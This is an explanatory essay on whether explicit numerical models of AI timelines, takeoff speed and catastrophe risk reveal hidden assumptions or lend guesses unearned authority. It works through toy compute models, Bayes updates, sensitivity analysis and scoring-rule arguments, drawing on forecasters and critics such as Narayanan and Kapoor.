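# Do Explicit Numbers Expose Hidden Assumptions in Debates About AI?

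## What is an explicit model of AI's future, and what is the dispute about?

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask when it will arrive, how fast it will improve from there, and how likely it is to end in disaster. People were giving numerical answers before the current AI boom. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, traces one method back to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 from an estimate of how many operations the brain performs each second. Since 2020, much of the argument has centered on larger and better documented models, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and the forecasts behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. People who build such models think the models bring assumptions into the open, while critics think they make guesses look like findings.

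An explicit model is a forecast written as quantities and a rule for combining them, so that another person can rerun it. The alternative is a forecast that stays in someone's head. In *Why Model?*, a lecture on simulation in the social sciences, Epstein (2008) pointed out that anyone who imagines an epidemic spreading is already running a model, but one whose assumptions nobody has written down or checked for consistency.

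Most of the models at issue produce a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline is usually a probability distribution, in which the forecaster spreads 100% of their belief over the possible dates. People tend to quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The median depends heavily on which level is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Many models instead forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

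Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the dispute is over how long it lasts. Here too, definitions of the start and end points vary. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Some other definitions start takeoff at about the point where Davidson's ends.

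### A small example

Compute here means the computation used to train an AI system. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. For example, if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, the same amount of training compute provides three times as much effective compute.

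Suppose that advanced AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows fourfold each year, reaching that level takes about five years, because five fours multiplied together make 1,024. If it grows tenfold each year, it takes three years. The wait in years equals the logarithm of the required multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. These assumptions and this formula form a complete explicit model, which anyone can rerun with a calculator.

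The growth rate and the required multiple are parameters, quantities that the model's author or user must set. Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes, and for a model this small the results fit in a table.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
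| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The bottom row of the table is in line with published estimates. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (the figure is from November 2026). Growth in software efficiency is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and it warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. Multiplying 5 by 10 gives the 50 in the table. At the ends of the 80% range for software, the 1,000-fold increase would take between fifteen months and three years.

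There is some evidence about the growth rate, though it is poor. The last two paragraphs give no evidence about the figure of 1,000, which I chose to simplify the arithmetic. A forecaster would need some basis for that figure, and the answer depends on it as heavily as on the growth rate. Raising the requirement from 1,000 to a million doubles the wait in every row.

Forecasters rarely commit to single values. Suppose one of them considers fourfold and tenfold annual growth equally likely, and thinks the requirement could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times today's effective compute, with equal chances for each factor of ten. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a growth rate and a requirement at random from those ranges, calculates the wait, and repeats this thousands of times. The median wait is about 3.7 years, with a tenth of the runs below 1.7 years and a tenth above 7. That spread reflects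 the forecaster's doubts about the two inputs, but not the possibility that the rule joining them is wrong.

Some forecasters adjust a model's output by judgement to reach a final view, called an all-things-considered forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, moved a model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because the model might have flaws and leaves out shortages of training data.

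### When the equation is the problem

A structural assumption is a choice about which factors a model contains and what equation joins them. The main one in the example is that enough compute, adjusted for software, will produce advanced AI. Davidson openly adopts a richer version of this assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the takeoff report. In that framework, capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and more work on algorithms. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, argues that today's kind of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence because it lacks a model of the world and the capacity to plan. Someone who agrees with LeCun would reject the structural assumption itself, so it would not matter to them whether the growth rate is 4 or 10.

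The example also assumes a constant growth rate, but growth might speed up if AI helps with AI research. If the yearly multiple still starts at 4 but doubles each year, to 8, then 16, then 32, the 1,000-fold increase takes a little over three years instead of five.

Even the definition of effective compute contains a structural assumption. Multiplying hardware by a single efficiency factor makes sense only if a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If this pattern holds generally, part of what forecasters count as software progress is a by-product of using more hardware, and the two cannot grow independently.

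Whether an assumption counts as a parameter or as part of a model's structure depends partly on whether the modeller has made it a setting. The AI Futures Project's model relies on an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Users can choose whether the time horizon grows by a constant factor or an increasing one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, found that switching to constant growth delayed the date for fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. He also thinks that, for takeoff, disputes about how to build the model currently matter more than evidence about the value of any parameter.

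A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. A crux is a point that would change the conclusion of one or both sides if they changed their minds about it. If two people agree that compute is what matters, its growth rate may well be a crux. The crux between either of them and LeCun is whether scaling up current methods will be enough.

### The two positions

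People who build explicit models start from Epstein's point that anyone who thinks advanced AI is decades away has already combined some evidence by some rule, and can only choose whether to show others how. The AI Futures Project calls its model a way to weigh considerations "transparently and explicitly". It acknowledges that many of the parameter values are intuitive guesses, which readers can replace on its website. For a similar reason, Carlsmith (2021) attached a probability to each step of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith thought numbers would communicate a best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and provoke more productive disagreement, and invited readers to substitute their own. On this view, a model is useful if readers can identify the input they reject, even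 if they don't believe the output.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the critics' case in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that probabilities have no authority by themselves, and that people trust them because they usually come from a sound method. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from records of similar drivers, and estimates of asteroid impacts rest on physics and thousands of observed small impacts. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have no comparable past cases or reliable theory behind them, so Narayanan and Kapoor contend that the number only restates the forecaster's judgement, yet people trust it as they would an insurer's estimate. This is the laundering objection, the charge that putting a guess through a model's calculations gives it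 unearned authority. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of extinction probabilities in public policy, especially to justify restrictions on AI development. They don't object to such forecasting as academic work, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects, can be worthwhile.

Both sides accept that many of the inputs are guesses. They disagree about the effect of writing those guesses down and multiplying them together.

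### Four tests, and a fifth question

Much of the argument runs together four questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Writing down a model helps make its assumptions visible, but modellers can miss assumptions in their own equations. The AI Futures Project realised only after publishing its earlier timeline model that it had implicitly treated software progress as getting no harder over time.

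An assumption may be visible and still be hard to criticize. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a ceiling on how far algorithms can improve, and its default range came from an internal poll. A critic can see that range and enter another, but has no measurement or argument to refute. Structural assumptions are hard to challenge for a different reason. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can rerun Davidson's model with their own parameters. This helps readers who doubt a value, but those who doubt the equations have to build a different model. Sarma and colleagues reported in 2026 that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested either Davidson's model or Cotra's.

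Sarma and colleagues report a critic's worry that people who start with different beliefs about the key parameters may largely keep their views after seeing the calculation. The model would then record their disagreement well but do little to end it. There are exceptions, at least among modellers. Kokotajlo lengthened a personal timeline in 2025, mostly because the group's new model conflicted with an intuition that Kokotajlo judged was probably wrong.

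Part of the dispute is whether people give a model's number more weight than the evidence behind it justifies. This depends on the audience as well as the model. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the probabilities "very lightly", but an author has little control over what readers repeat.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the 1,000-fold example, every assumption named so far is visible. Critics can use data to challenge the growth rate, but they can only object that the 1,000 figure has no support. None of this will persuade someone who shares LeCun's doubts. A newspaper could accurately report that "a model shows advanced AI arriving in three to five years" while leaving out everything a reader needs to judge the claim.

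A model that states every assumption can still be badly wrong, and a correct forecast may come from a careless model that got lucky. Models can also serve purposes other than prediction. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will strike. As Sarma and colleagues note, no one can grade a forecast of an event that has not happened, so AI timelines cannot yet be graded on their final predictions. But critics can check forecasts of intermediate quantities. For example, they can compare a 2020 forecast of growth in training compute or software efficiency with what has happened since.

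## Why would writing a number down reveal an assumption?

Defenders of explicit numbers argue that writing one down can reveal an assumption in several ways, and each works only under certain conditions. The simplest is by committing people to a more specific claim. Two people can agree that something is "likely" or will happen "soon" while believing quite different things, but this is harder when they have to agree on a number.

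A US intelligence estimate of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%. The official had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members and found that, although they had agreed on the wording, they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. In the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a table of how people read such phrases, analysts most often put "serious possibility" at 60%, but only about half came within ten points of that.

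Kent tried to standardize the vocabulary by tying words to odds, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. A first attempt had eleven grades of likelihood, but Kent cut them to five because the evidence was too thin to support such fine distinctions. This limits what a number can reveal, since a precise one is informative only if the forecaster can tell 60% from 70%.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that a space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance, though an expert might call both "unlikely". He cites studies in which the best forecasters' estimates became less accurate when rounded, for example from 23% to 20%. Those forecasters had practised on many questions whose answers became known, which nobody has done for AI catastrophe.

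Alexander also concedes that a probability does not show how much its author knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. Alexander advises asking people what their number is based on. Kent preferred to keep the bare word "possible" for events nobody could put odds on. Alexander would say 50% even in total ignorance, but that answer depends on how you divide up the outcomes. Catastrophe gets 50% if the only other outcome is "no catastrophe", but a third if you split "no catastrophe" into "great benefits" and "little change".

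Vague words can carry information that a number loses. A reader of an earlier essay by Alexander pointed out that listeners can tell from "a fairly small chance" of a computer breaking down that the speaker hasn't looked into it, while "0.05" sounds like a figure from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection begins with what happens when that label is lost.

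### Two routes to 10%

Two people can also agree on a number for the whole claim while disagreeing about its parts. Suppose Ana and Ben each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Both assume that some advanced kind of AI would have to arrive by 2040 and then cause one. Ana thinks the AI is as likely as not to arrive but would probably be safe, so she multiplies 50% by 20%. Ben doubts that it will arrive but would be very worried if it did, so he multiplies 20% by 50%.

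| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI arrives by 2040 | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 20% | 50% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **10%** | **10%** |
| After a research breakthrough | 16% | 25% |
| After the AI arrives | 20% | 50% |
| After an encouraging safety result | 2.9% | 4% |

The breakthrough in the fourth row would be four times as likely if the AI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, therefore multiplies the odds of arrival by four. Ana's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. Neither has learned anything about safety, so the second step doesn't change. The safety result would be four times as likely if the AI were safe as if it weren't, and it doesn't change the first step.

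Two people who seemed to agree will be thirty points apart if the AI arrives. Neither would have known that they disagreed if someone had asked only for their totals. They can also settle part of the argument early, since they will know by 2040 at the latest whose forecast of the AI's arrival was better, and they could bet on it today.

The split only works if both people mean the same thing by each step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a guide from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI on how to quantify risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They write that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show which one drives the risk, but that experts estimating a narrow step may each imagine a different mechanism. Their combined answers can then describe a chain of events that none of them had in mind.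 If Ana's 20% is about terrorists misusing the AI and Ben's 50% is about the AI seizing power, they appear in the table to disagree about one question when they are answering two.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecaster who predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can claim success after almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If yearly damages barely change, something in the model is wrong, and the modelers can look for the error.

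A probability is harder to score than a quantity, because a 10% forecast is compatible with the event happening and with it not happening. People can check whether the things a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, but that takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A catastrophe forecast will never provide those. People might still be able to check its intermediate steps, or a statement the forecaster makes in advance about what would change their mind. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that a doubling or less would be evidence for longer ones. Readers can hold Kokotajlo to that within a year, even though the forecast itself runs for decades.

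### Changing one input

Two people who share a model can change one input, keep the rest fixed, and see how much of their disagreement that input explains. Several groups have built websites for this purpose. On one of them, users can try their own parameters and policies in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy.

The comments under a forecast update, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), show how such a conversation can start. One commenter placed their own timeline between those of Lifland and Kokotajlo. After looking at their numbers more closely, they decided this was wrong and admitted that their views were not very stable. Another reader asked for the commenter's values for every adjustable parameter in the AI Futures Project's model; without a shared model, that reader could only have asked for reasons.

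A little direct evidence suggests that a knowledgeable reader can catch a bad number. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them and the reasoning behind them with false versions. The expert objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, in a field with records of past attacks. I expect reviewers would catch a much smaller share of false numbers about AI systems that don't exist yet.

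Sensitivity analysis helps people find the inputs worth arguing about, but it can mislead when inputs interact. In the previous section's small model, fourfold growth and a requirement of 1,000 times today's effective compute gave a wait of 5 years. Raising only growth, to tenfold, shortens the wait by 2 years. Raising only the requirement, to a million times today's effective compute, lengthens it by 5. Someone who tested each change separately might expect both together to give 8 years, but the model gives 6.

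Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture these combinations as a cube with the modeller's best guess at its centre. Changing one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are far from the best guess. With three inputs, the tests stay inside a sphere that fills about half the cube, and with ten, the equivalent region fills only 0.25% of it. A Monte Carlo simulation can reach the corners because it varies all the inputs together. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that some modellers avoid such methods because an honest range of results can be too wide to satisfy the people who wanted an answer.

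Sometimes it makes no sense to change one input and keep the others fixed. Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation was 2034 assuming constant growth in the time horizon, and 2030 when Kokotajlo also used the faster growth rate of recent years. But Kokotajlo wondered whether the other settings should stay the same. Someone who changes their mind about how time horizons grow may also have changed their mind about how long a time horizon full automation requires.

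### If the inputs are guesses

The AI Futures Project builds models even though many of the inputs are guesses, partly to let others see its assumptions. Its members also find it hard to combine so many considerations in their heads, and say the model helps them decide which arguments deserve attention. They suspect, too, that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Improving the model changed their forecasts more than new evidence did over the same months, so the work revealed at least some assumptions to the modelers themselves.

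Alexander defended guessed inputs more generally in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013). The main example is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In its usual form, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors guess that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of having cancer. The right answer is 7.8%, because so many more women are healthy that false alarms outnumber detected cancers.

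If a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and makes up a figure of 5%, the calculation gives 30%. Even a guess of 10%, ten times too high, gives 48%, which is much closer to the truth than 80%. Writing out the calculation reveals that it needs a figure for how common the disease is, which the doctors had ignored when they relied on intuition.

This is a good argument for made-up inputs, but it depends heavily on the example. Nobody disputes Bayes' rule, and the doctor knows how accurate the test is and is missing only one figure. In a model of AI progress, people dispute the equation itself, and a dozen figures may be missing.

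People who excuse a war under one president may condemn the same war under another. Alexander also argues that they would find this harder if they had to put a number on the suffering before they knew what question it would be used to answer. The equivalent for AI would be to fix a model's inputs before seeing the date it produces, which is difficult when the modeller can rerun it in seconds.

Alexander treats a made-up model as a second opinion alongside intuition, not a replacement for it. The model and intuition make different kinds of errors, and Alexander warns that following arithmetic can also lead people to give everything they own to a cult.

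### One bad link

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined that danger in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). Sequence thinking breaks a decision into a chain of questions, takes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the weight given to any uncertain one.

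Karnofsky's example of a chain is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson gives each of its ten propositions a probability of 50% to 80%. At 70% each, the whole chain has a 2.8% chance of holding, which might be enough to justify the cost. If one of the ten should have been 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 4 in ten million, however carefully the other nine were estimated. An equally unlikely condition that Hanson forgot to list would lower the chance just as much.

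If someone averages five rough estimates with equal weight, one completely wrong estimate can move the average by at most 20 percentage points. Averaging gives no such protection if all five estimates share the same mistake.

Karnofsky argues that cluster thinking is better for making the final decision but much worse for showing anyone how you made it. Many of its inputs are rules of thumb from personal experience that people can barely identify, let alone explain. A cluster thinker who is asked for a reason may give a single weak one that wasn't the main basis for the decision. GiveWell found that its cost-effectiveness calculations were probably more useful for provoking debate and raising new questions than for ranking its top charities. Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, though he wouldn't rely on it for the final decision.

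The AI Futures Project already works somewhat like this. Kokotajlo gives some weight to the model, some to a simple extrapolation of AI revenue, and some to a gut feeling about the pace of progress. This limits how much a bad equation can skew the final forecast, but it also means the forecast includes judgements that readers can't reproduce.

### What stays hidden

A list of numbers can't show what its author left out. If weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, Ana's and Ben's totals are both too low, and changing their four inputs won't reveal the omission. The numbers also don't show why the author chose one equation over another. Saltelli and colleagues point out that different teams can build quite different models from the same data.

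Some researchers have proposed a wider check for models that inform policy, called sensitivity auditing. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) recommends organised scepticism towards the whole process of building a model, including uncertainties that nobody can quantify. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) adds the interests and power relationships behind the model. An auditor of an AI timeline might ask who paid for it and which factors its authors considered and dropped, which the parameter table doesn't show.

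Defenders of explicit models reply that unwritten forecasts have the same gaps. When people ask Epstein whether a model is valid, he likes to ask whether they can validate their own. The AI Futures Project eventually found the hidden assumption about software progress in its earlier model, and assumptions are easier to find in a written equation than in an intuition. I find this argument persuasive against someone whose intuition has no better basis than the model's guesses.

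The argument is less persuasive against someone with relevant experience. An expert asked whether a government's hackers will break into a network can draw on a sense of how often such attacks succeed by any route. If a modeller asks the same expert about only three specific routes, the answer leaves out any others. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than making a single overall estimate. That usually happens when there are records of how often the step succeeds but not of how it succeeds.

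## How could a calculation launder a guess?

People who say that a model launders guesses may mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence. The small model from the first section is open to four of these charges. Its requirement of 1,000 times today's effective compute is arbitrary. Its structure also assumes part of the answer, because every setting produces a date as long as effective compute keeps growing, so nobody can use the model to express LeCun's view that scaling up current methods will never be enough. The format may lend the result authority, because "5.0 years" sounds like a measurement. Finally, an author could have tried different requirements until the date suited an employer or funder.

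Answering one of these charges may not answer the others. An honest author can still choose arbitrary numbers, and a bad equation can give wrong results even with good data.

### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize the inputs in a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

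One way to estimate a probability is induction, which means counting similar past cases. Someone has to decide which cases are similar enough to form the "reference class". For car insurance this choice matters little, and might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder in geopolitics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that no country had left the eurozone when people were trying to predict whether Greece would, but they could still look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much further from any precedent. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these helps to estimate how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

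Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, so it isn't clear when a comparison becomes too loose to use. One reader replied that the right reference class is encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That class gives a high risk, while a class of past panics about new machines would give a low one. Counting cases can't settle which class to use, so the reader's suggestion seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor.

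A probability can also be deduced from a trusted theory. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the physics of asteroid impacts. The assumption also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

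That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which lets a forecaster give a probability without explaining it. They call this "feelings dressed up as numbers". When they read the reasons that participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 100 or more, they found speculation instead of quantitative models.

This finding limits how much the essay can show about explicit models. The tournament forecasters had mostly skipped the calculation, whereas a timeline model uses at least some recorded data, such as past growth in training compute. But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments applies to these models too. A careful forecaster must allow for the model being wrong, and no model can estimate the probability of its own failure. Lifland, for example, used judgement to adjust for possible flaws in a model.

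Such judgements can be unstable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal blames anchoring, people's tendency to guess close to numbers they have just seen or are used to.

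The survey respondents were members of the public, and someone who has researched an input for a year should give a steadier answer. Still, the survey suggests that we can test whether an input is arbitrary by asking for it in another format, or asking another informed person, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Every model of advanced AI contains some guesses, so this criticism always applies to some degree. It is more serious for some models than for others, and sensitivity analysis can help measure how serious it is.

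### Could a track record help?

People might reasonably trust a forecaster who can't explain a number but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, the mistake that worries them most.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. Each forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened.

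Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and F assigns it 0.1% while G assigns it 1%. F scores 0.009 more than G if the event doesn't happen and 2.3 less if it does, so F gains about 0.007 on average per event of this kind. But F and G disagree only about events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one in a hundred. Over all events, F's average lead is about 0.000025, while luck moves the score on a typical question by several tenths.

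If G's floor is ε, F's average lead is proportional to ε². The number of forecasts needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, or as 1/ε⁴ here. With a floor of 0.01, each person would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error, each would need about a trillion.

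These figures depend on F and G forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, luck on the ordinary ones would cancel out because F and G give identical answers to those. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rough calculation then gives about 100,000 forecasts, or about 1,000 if the questions covered only events with true probabilities below 1%. Such a test would be demanding, but it could detect the exaggeration, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong.

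Their argument about extinction mostly holds after this correction. Someone who forecast a thousand other rare events well might still be bad at forecasting AI, because there is no reference class for the forecaster's skill either. Similarly, a good record on elections wouldn't make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land.

They also argue that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability can never recover if it happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report something near the top of their range. Someone who gives equal weight to 1% and 1 in 10,000 should report about 0.5%. But that is also the right figure for a decision-maker weighing expected losses. It looks inflated only if you expected a typical value from the range.

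### When the equation supplies the answer

A model can have excellent data and still get its conclusion from an assumption about structure. titotal illustrates this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The deaths follow a power law. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the chance of an attack killing at least a given number of people falls along a straight line. Extending that line to the whole world population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years.

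titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the true line curves slightly downward, the answer could be a thousand times lower or more. The slope also changed during the period, with the exponent ranging from 1.5 to 3. Over seven factors of ten, the gap between those two exponents changes the result about thirty-billion-fold.

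The records contain no attacks anywhere near that size, so whoever extended the line was guessing that it stays straight. A critic can test how much the answer depends on that guess by fitting a different curve to the same attacks and comparing the results.

Every model rules out some possibilities, so that alone is a weak objection. The objection becomes serious if another structure fits the evidence equally well but leads to a different conclusion, or if no plausible setting could have produced the opposite answer. Critics have to show one of these for each model. Extending the same line by one factor of ten, for example, might be quite safe.

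### What a percentage adds

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that prominent people had held similar views for years, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. But Hinton has said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

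These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Axios explained that some people use "p(doom)" for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who sees several estimates between 10% and 25% in one list might mistake them for repeated measurements that roughly agree. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks more specifically how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Readers can compare answers to a question this clear, but the answers may still be guesses.

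A figure like Hinton's is a gut feeling and doesn't come from an explicit model. If readers trust it too much, the cause must be the number itself or the fame of the person who gave it. Adding a model could increase that trust, because equations look impressive, or reduce it, because the model shows which parts are guesses. Finding out which happens would take experiments on readers. Readers may give any published number more authority than it deserves, but not every audience will necessarily do so.

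One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests a different problem. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic. In their account, experts translate vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. They would rather drop the numbers. But Khan doesn't seem to have been overawed by 15%, since she thought it was small when many experts thought it was large. Kent found much the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility", so going back to words wouldn't solve it.

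### Why public policy is a special case

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander's defense of putting probabilities on unique events. But they object to using extinction estimates in policy, partly on grounds of accuracy and partly on grounds of legitimacy. Readers could ignore odds they published for the Kentucky Derby, but people can't opt out of a law, so a government owes them an explanation for it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

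Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models. If officials rely on a forecaster's estimate of 10% that the forecaster can't explain, they can't explain the restriction either. This would be a problem even if the estimate happened to be right.

An explicit model might help here because the public can examine it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. In the meantime, they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

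Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were making forecasts of their own. They claim, for instance, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asked how large the increase would be, and what range of risk estimates their preferred policies were meant for.

A decision can imply a probability even when the people making it refuse to state one. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower, even if no official has stated a figure.

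Narayanan and Kapoor's rule would reject this measure no matter how high the risk was, because a policy whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe can't be helpful if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on this principle. Someone who accepts it can oppose a restriction without believing that the risk is below any particular figure, and a better forecast might not change their mind.

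Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. For asteroids, you can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, and then how much a deflection program would reduce it. An equivalent baseline for AI is hard to define, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. In the $100 trillion example, the "tenth" matters as much as the chance of catastrophe, and a forecaster would have to estimate it separately.

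Hickman's best evidence comes from the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, when news articles gave conflicting answers about whether it would. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for using probabilities in public affairs, but the question was settled within three months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting skill has proved valuable in geopolitics. Hickman doesn't put much weight on the exact extinction figure either, and thinks policymakers benefit more from identifying events that might lead to a catastrophe.

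Hickman also gives an invented example in which the numbers are inconsistent. Someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the person raises the risk to one in a thousand. But even if every route to catastrophe went through such an attack, the new risk could be at most one in a million divided by 1%, or one in 10,000. The mistake arguably helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have noticed an inconsistency if the person had moved from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

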